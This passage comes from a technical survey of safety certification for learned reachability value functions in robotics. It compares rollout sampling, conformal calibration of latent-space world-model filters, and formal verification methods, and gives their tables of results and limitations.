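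The 95% also applies only to disturbances like those in the calibration runs, which were random accelerations of up to 0.1 in each direction that partly cancel over time. This estimator never uses the measurements to correct its velocity estimate, so a constant acceleration of 0.1 would make the velocity error reach 0.5 after five seconds, almost seven times the calibrated radius. The reachability calculation covers worst-case disturbances, but only within limits that depend on this radius.

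The method also needs a limit on how fast the error can grow between measurements. The example uses 0.0146 per second, which is too low because the random accelerations alone can change the velocity error by 0.1 per second. Measurements are only 0.02 seconds apart, so correcting this would add about 0.01 to the radius.

### Safe sets learned from camera images

A person can recognize some failures in an image, such as spilled sweets, even though nobody can write a formula for the distance to them. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) computes safe sets for such failures inside a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. In one of the paper's tasks, z has 544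 numbers.

Training has to supply everything that the car and the disc provided by formula:

- **The failure label.** A classifier ℓ(z), trained on images labelled as safe or failed, takes the place of the margin l. It is negative for failures.
- **The dynamics.** The world model's predictions replace the equations of motion.
- **The value.** Another network learns a function V(z) that should satisfy V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions of the expected V(z′) }, where z′ is the predicted next state. This is the discrete-time counterpart of the variational inequality, and training adds a discount factor so that the calculation converges.

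A safety filter then uses V in place of Ṽ, and its safety policy picks the action with the highest predicted value.

### Why rollouts inside the model are weak evidence

When a system's equations are known, a rollout tests the value network against dynamics that don't depend on training. A rollout inside a world model uses the same learned dynamics and classifier that produced the value function, so an error in either one carries over to both the value function and the rollout. A large sample of successful imagined rollouts shows that the value network agrees with the world model, but it doesn't bound how often the real robot fails.

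*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid a grey disc and a purple rectangle. The training images never show the car inside the rectangle. When the world model predicts a drive into the rectangle, the car jumps to a safe place in the next predicted images. Imagined rollouts that cross the rectangle can therefore pass the test, however many the tester runs.

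The choice of starting states is also a problem. A random list of 544 numbers may not correspond to any real image, so the volume of a claimed set in latent space has no clear meaning. Nakamura and colleagues start their imagined rollouts from real observations and stop them after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the training data. Huriot and colleagues point out that a single latent state can also represent several true states, some of which may be safe and others not.

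Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

### What the calibration of a latent filter covers

Seo and colleagues try to keep the robot away from situations that the world model doesn't know. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and use the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty u. The measure leaves out the randomness that each network itself predicts, so that an unpredictable but familiar situation doesn't count as unknown. The new margin is

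min { ℓ(z), κ(ū − u) },

where ū is the highest permitted uncertainty and κ a scale factor. The reachability calculation then treats unfamiliar situations as failures and steers away from them in advance.

Conformal prediction chooses the uncertainty threshold ū from recorded trajectories held out of training. Steps within a trajectory depend on each other, so each trajectory contributes one score, a high quantile of its uncertainties. The method guarantees that the uncertainty of a familiar transition stays below ū with a chosen probability.

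This limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit the share of dangerous situations that the filter misses, because the calibration data contain only familiar transitions. With an infinite ū, the filter would satisfy the guarantee without ever flagging anything. The filter flags an unfamiliar hazard only if the networks' predictions differ enough to exceed ū. It can also be too cautious, as Huriot and colleagues object, since an unfamiliar situation may be harmless.

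Other thresholds in these systems have different purposes. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user shows the robot an image of what to avoid, and a calibrated similarity threshold determines the size of the failure set around that image. Each new image creates a new failure set, so a failure rate measured for one image doesn't apply to the next. The user often simply chooses the level δ at which the filter takes over, as in the standard filter that *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes.

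### Trials with real outcomes

Nakamura and colleagues first tested their filter on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid solution exists. The world model learned from 2,000 trajectories of images and headings. They report an F1 score of 0.984 for the learned safety monitor, which is equivalent to an intersection over union of 0.969. Both measures weight the two kinds of error equally. They also report that the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. This relative figure sets no upper limit on the failure rate, because a drop from 11 failures to 4 would produce it, as would a drop from 1,100 to 400.

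On a real robot arm, human operators could grasp and lift an open bag of sweets freely while the filter corrected movements that would have caused a spill. It also worked with other bag colours and backgrounds. Seo and colleagues tested their version on three camera-based tasks in simulation and on hardware, including one where a person steers the arm to pull blocks from a Jenga tower. They report that the filter detected risky situations early and proposed safe, familiar actions. These trials show that the approach can work on hardware, but bounding the failure probability requires counting failures in independent runs that represent later use.

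Such runs can also replace the calibration inside the model. The tester puts the robot in N starting situations drawn at random from those it will face, and records the learned value of each first image. The learned safety policy then takes over, and a person judges whether the run failed. Setting δ to the highest learned value among the failed runs is again the one-variable scenario program. With 300 runs, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 1% of starting situations both fail and have a learned value above δ. This holds however wrong the world model is, because the runs are real and a person labels the failures. If the camera, the world model or the policy changes, the tester needs new runs.

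## When is a worst-case certificate still possible?

Random sampling can only put an upper bound on the share of a claimed set that is unsafe. To rule out unsafe states, an engineer needs a proof that covers every state in the set. Researchers have produced such proofs for small networks in systems with up to eight state variables, and for small neighbourhoods of single states in systems with twelve. Most of these proofs rely on checking an inequality that involves only the network, its slopes and the dynamics, rather than on simulation, because a computer can bound such an expression over a whole region.

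### From a residual bound to a set

Let r again be the rate at which Ṽ changes along a trajectory steered by π̃. If Ṽ ≤ l and r ≥ −κ at every state and time, a level shift of κT removes every false-safe state. To prove this, Givens and colleagues define W = Ṽ − κ(T − t), which has the same spatial gradient as Ṽ but a time derivative that is higher by κ. The corresponding rate for W is therefore never negative, and W never exceeds l, so W is a subsolution and cannot exceed V. It follows that Ṽ ≤ V + κ(T − t). Wherever V ≤ 0, Ṽ is at most κT, so the set where Ṽ ≤ κT contains the true tube.

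The bound on r must hold everywhere a trajectory can go. If a car moves at 0.6 m/s and the horizon is one second, the checked region has to extend 0.6 m beyond the claimed states.

### Searching until no violation exists

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove a bound of this kind for a trained network. They use another form of the equation for V, ∂V/∂t + min(0, H) = 0, and require two conditions at every state and time in the domain:

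|Ṽ(x, T) − l(x)| ≤ e₁ and |∂Ṽ/∂t + min(0, H)| ≤ e₂.

They show that Ṽ is then within e = e₁ + e₂T of V at the start. This is easy to check in the dangerous direction, where Ṽ is too high. The condition on e₂ means that Ṽ falls by at most e₂ per second, both along a trajectory steered by π̃ and at a fixed state as time passes. The fixed-state limit implies that with T − s seconds left, Ṽ exceeds the margin l by at most e₁ + e₂(T − s). After s seconds of driving, Ṽ has fallen by at most e₂s, so the margin is below the starting value of Ṽ by at most e₂s + e₁ + e₂(T − s) = e₁ + e₂T, whatever s is.

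The method alternates between training and proof:

1. Train the network on random points. The loss combines the average error with the largest error in each batch, since a single bad region determines the bound.
2. Write Ṽ, its slopes and the dynamics as a formula, and let a solver called dReal search for a state and time that violate either condition.
3. If dReal finds one, train further with a tenth of the samples drawn near it, and search again.
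4. If dReal shows that no violating point exists, the bound is proved. Reduce the target for e by 10% and continue.

Because the solver uses a small numerical tolerance, it may report a violation that isn't real, but if it finds no violation, none exists.

If e is a proved bound on the error in the learned value function Ṽ, then every state with Ṽ > e is truly safe, and every truly safe state has Ṽ > −e. States with Ṽ between −e and e remain undecided.

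Solanki and colleagues report results for a system with two state variables, the position and velocity of an object with controllable acceleration. The task is to find the states the object can reach within one second from a disc of starting states. The network has one hidden layer of 16 neurons.

| Target for e | Further training | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Proved |
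| 0.270 | – | 22 s | Violation found |
| 0.270 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Proved |
| 0.243 | – | 5,537 s | Proved |
| 0.219 | – | 237 s | Violation found |

Further training could not bring even the sampled errors below the last target, so 0.243 is the best proved bound. This bound is fairly loose, because shifting the function that describes the starting disc, x₁² + x₂² − 0.5, by 0.243 would increase the disc's radius from 0.71 to 0.86.

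The solver ran for about two and three quarter hours in total. Solanki and colleagues say that dReal limits network size in practice. For comparison, Givens and colleagues' networks have three layers of 512 neurons.

### Why the bound may stay large

Even an unlimited solver might not find a small bound. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) shows that a network has a small training loss if its values and slopes are both close to V's. But V can have creases, where it has no single slope to match.

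When the car is 0.8 m from the centre of the disc and heading straight at it with two seconds left, turning left and turning right are equally good, so V is lowest at this heading and rises sharply on both sides. A smooth Ṽ close to V must have a point near this heading where its slope in the heading is zero. At that point steering has no effect on Ṽ, so Ṽ falls by about 0.5 per second, as if the car were driving straight on. κ is therefore at least about 0.5, and the level shift κT is at least about one metre.

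The actual error of Ṽ can be far smaller than the worst-case bound, because a car that drifts slightly off the crease immediately has a direction to turn. The bound is calculated as if the largest violation lasted for the whole horizon. A smooth network can reduce κ only by staying well below V near the crease, which excludes safe states. Jang and Xiao's value function can avoid this problem because it is the maximum of four smooth candidates, so it can have a crease too.

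### Faster ways to bound a network

Newer verifiers replace the exact formula with simpler bounds. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, divide the state space into small cells. Within each cell, two straight lines enclose each neuron's activation curve, and combining these lines layer by layer gives linear bounds on the network's output.

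Bounding the slopes is harder, because the slope of a network is a product with one factor per layer. If a factor a is at least a₀ and a factor b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and therefore

ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀.

The right-hand side contains no product of two unknowns, so it is easy to bound. If the bounds in a cell are too loose to be conclusive, the program splits the cell and tries again. It can process many cells in parallel on a graphics processor. The method works with smooth activations and handles larger networks than solvers like dReal.

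*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies a general-purpose verifier in the same way. The verifier bounds any expression written as a computation graph, discards the parts of the domain where the bounds show that the inequality holds, and subdivides the rest. The tutorial covers inequalities for stability and for barrier functions, and CARe's two conditions have the same general form.

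Dividing the state space into cells can also give bounds on a value function without a neural network. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) computes such bounds and refines only the cells that the bounds don't yet classify. Its result therefore has a proven error bound, unlike an ordinary grid solution. But methods that divide the state space tend to need many more cells as the number of variables grows.

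### Proving that the system stays inside a set

A set is safe if it contains no failures and the system never leaves it, even if Ṽ is far from V. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves these two properties for systems that move in discrete steps under a fixed policy. If every state in the set leads to another state in the set, the system stays inside forever, so this guarantee has no time horizon, unlike those from rollouts.

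Their networks use ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and the network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons. The search for a counterexample becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. If the program has no solution, no counterexample exists.

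A network with N neurons can have up to 2ᴺ activation patterns. Yang and colleagues therefore train the network to give neighbouring states the same pattern, and they remove most counterexamples with a gradient search, which needs less compute, before running the exact search. Removing counterexamples tends to shrink the set, so they also add back safe states that enter the set in one step.

They succeeded on all nine of their tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The table shows five of them. Recovery here is the share of states from which the fixed policy stays safe for 100 steps, so it doesn't count states that only a better policy could keep safe.

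| Task | Variables | Dynamics | Time for final proof | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | Linear | 0.5 s | 0.94 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | Linear | 1.4 s | 0.75 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Nonlinear | 172 s | 0.40 |
| Four-legged robot | 5 | Nonlinear | 312 s | 0.87 |
| Robot arm | 6 | Linear | 5.5 s | 0.40 |

The number of variables doesn't determine the proof time. The robot arm has the most variables, but its proof took only 5.5 seconds, although 14 earlier attempts had found counterexamples. Proofs take longer for nonlinear dynamics because the method replaces those dynamics with another neural network, which adds neurons to the program.

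This replacement also limits the guarantee. The proof for the four-legged robot applies to a network fitted to data about its motion, and the obstacle constraint is also a fitted network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch with the real robot. To extend the proof to the robot itself, an engineer would need a proved bound on the fitting errors and a margin large enough to cover them.

Success isn't guaranteed either. Yang and colleagues list cases in which training never removes all counterexamples, the program runs out of time, or the set shrinks until it is empty.

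### Checking only the boundary

A control barrier function b(x) describes a set, where b(x) ≥ 0, that some control can keep the system in indefinitely. In continuous time, the system can leave this set only by crossing its boundary, so the proof needs to show only that the set contains no failures and that at every boundary state some control keeps the system from moving outwards.

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses this to verify ReLU networks exactly. A line between a safe and an unsafe state must cross the boundary, which gives the first linear piece of the network to check. The program then switches one neuron at a time to find neighbouring pieces that also touch the boundary, until it has them all. For each piece, it first tries a simple test that is sufficient for safety, and solves the exact nonlinear problem only if that test fails. It also checks the places where pieces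 meet, because the slope of b jumps there.

| System | Variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Pieces on the boundary | SEEV | Earlier exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 4 × 16 | 136 | 0.65 s | 37 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60 s | 299 s |
| High-order system | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22 s | Over 3 hours |

dReal needed more than three hours on the first and last of these systems, and it could not be applied directly to the spacecraft. The eight-variable result is less general than it seems. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier proofs with four to eight variables concern special systems whose variables are successive derivatives of one quantity, and SEEV's test system comes from that earlier work.

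The size of the network matters at least as much as the number of variables. For the spacecraft, doubling the width of a two-layer network from 8 to 16 neurons increased the number of boundary pieces from 2,753 to 204,175. A stronger training penalty on differences between neighbouring patterns reduced the wider network's count to 13,930. Without the penalty, verification of the wider network timed out.

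Zhang and colleagues say that higher dimensions remain a challenge and that exact verification of other activations is an open problem. The method therefore doesn't apply to DeepReach networks, which use sine activations.

### One neighbourhood at a time

For systems with more variables, one can still prove that a small ball of states is safe. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, do this for tasks where the system must reach a target without failing. They simulate the learned policy once from the centre of the ball, without disturbances, and record its controls. They then bound how far any other trajectory with the same controls can stray from the simulated one.

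Suppose that one step of the dynamics multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, and that the disturbance adds at most w per step. If the ball has radius a, a trajectory that starts inside it is, after t steps, within

Lᵗa + w(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)

of the simulated one. The ball is safe if the simulated trajectory keeps a larger margin than this distance requires and then reaches the target with enough room to spare.

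The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so the network can be any size. But the distance grows quickly. With L = 1.1 and no disturbance, the radius of a ball grows from 0.05 to 0.21 in 15 steps and to 0.87 in 30. Li and colleagues' other version solves a series of convex optimisation problems, which can give tighter bounds but takes longer.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on a 12-variable drone race and a 10-variable highway overtaking task, where a check takes about a tenth of a second. With random disturbances, the learned policy succeeded from 88.9% of the states in the learned set for the drone and 99.2% for the car. It always succeeded from the certified states. A real drone also succeeded from all 50 certified starts, not counting a few crashes that they attribute to low batteries and tracking camera failures.

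Certifying a whole set requires covering it with balls. Checking the 155 billion balls of radius 0.05 needed to cover a nine-dimensional unit cube would take nearly 500 years at ten checks per second. The method is more practical during operation, when only the neighbourhood of the current state matters. The certificate then also allows for errors in the estimate of that state, as long as they are smaller than the ball's radius.

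### A residual bound from samples

None of these proofs covers a network of ConDR's size on nine or thirteen variables. The only option for such systems is the sampled estimate of κ, which holds on 99% of the domain with 99.9% confidence. Givens and colleagues obtain it by sorting the violations at their 200,000 random points and taking the 198,137th.

The table shows the estimates and the share of the sampled volume that each network marks as unsafe after the level shift. The horizon is one second.

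| System | ConDR: κ | ConDR: unsafe volume | DeepReach: κ | DeepReach: unsafe volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 0.004 | 9.7% | 0.018 | 11.6% |
| Air6D | 0.033 | 9.4% | 0.056 | 12.9% |
| Three cars, 9 variables | 0.054 | 24.7% | 0.083 | 37.9% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 0.158 | 7.1% | 0.231 | 12.4% |

Part of the difference in volume comes from the theorem. ConDR's construction ensures that Ṽ ≤ l, but DeepReach's does not, so DeepReach's level has to rise by κ(T + 1) instead of κT, which is twice as much when T = 1.

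The remaining 1% can break the containment theorem. Suppose, for example, that r is −10 during one hundredth of a second, which is 1% of the domain, and never negative at any other time. The rest of the domain has no violation, so the estimate of κ could be zero. But every trajectory passes through that interval, and Ṽ can fall by 0.1 during it. Ṽ may therefore be 0.1 too high before the interval wherever the worst margin comes after it.

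Violations in a small region of space can have a similar effect. Jang and Xiao show that an overestimate of b requires violations that add up to at least b along a single trajectory. A trajectory has no volume, so all of those violations could lie in the untested 1%. Like Givens and colleagues, Solanki and colleagues don't treat a sampled bound as a formal certificate. Their theorem can turn the bound into an approximate set, but only the solver's proof makes that set a certificate.

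More points would close the gap only with a limit on how fast r changes. Given such a limit, a dense enough set of points would prove the bound everywhere, but Zhang and colleagues think the required density would take too much computation. Air3D has four dimensions including time, so 200,000 points would form a grid with about 21 points per axis. The three-car problem has ten dimensions including time, and the same number of points would give only about 3.4 per axis.

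The sampled bound also doesn't measure what share of the claimed states is unsafe. If there is no disturbance, rollouts can bound that share directly. If 200,000 rollouts from a fixed claimed set produce no failures, at most 0.0035% of the set is unsafe, with the same 99.9% confidence. The residual is more useful when there is an opponent, because each rollout tests only one sequence of the opponent's actions.

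### Proof and sampling compared

| Method | What it establishes | Most variables tested | Network | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solanki and colleagues | No unsafe state above the shifted level | 2 | 16 neurons | 1.5 hours for the tightest proof |
| Yang and colleagues | A fixed policy never leaves the set | 6 | 64 neurons | Up to 5 minutes for the final proof |
| Zhang and colleagues | Some control always keeps the system in the set | 8 | Up to 64 neurons on 8 variables | 22 seconds on 8 variables |
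| Li and colleagues | One ball of states reaches the target safely | 12 | Any size | About 0.1 seconds per ball |
| Givens and colleagues | The residual is small on 99% of the domain | 13 | 1,536 neurons | 200,000 evaluations |
| Clean rollouts, no disturbance | At most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe | No limit in principle | Any size | 36,823 rollouts for ε = 10⁻³ at β = 10⁻¹⁶ |

The times come from different computers and different problems, so only large differences are meaningful. The proofs also require more information than rollouts, which need only a simulator that can start from any state. Solvers and bound propagation require explicit equations for the dynamics, and the Lipschitz method requires a valid upper bound on how fast trajectories separate.

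A failed proof attempt can also be hard to interpret. An exact verifier that finishes returns either a proof or a counterexample, but a method based on bounds may fail to verify a safe set because the bounds are too loose. Even a real violation of the residual condition doesn't show that any state in the claimed safe set is unsafe.
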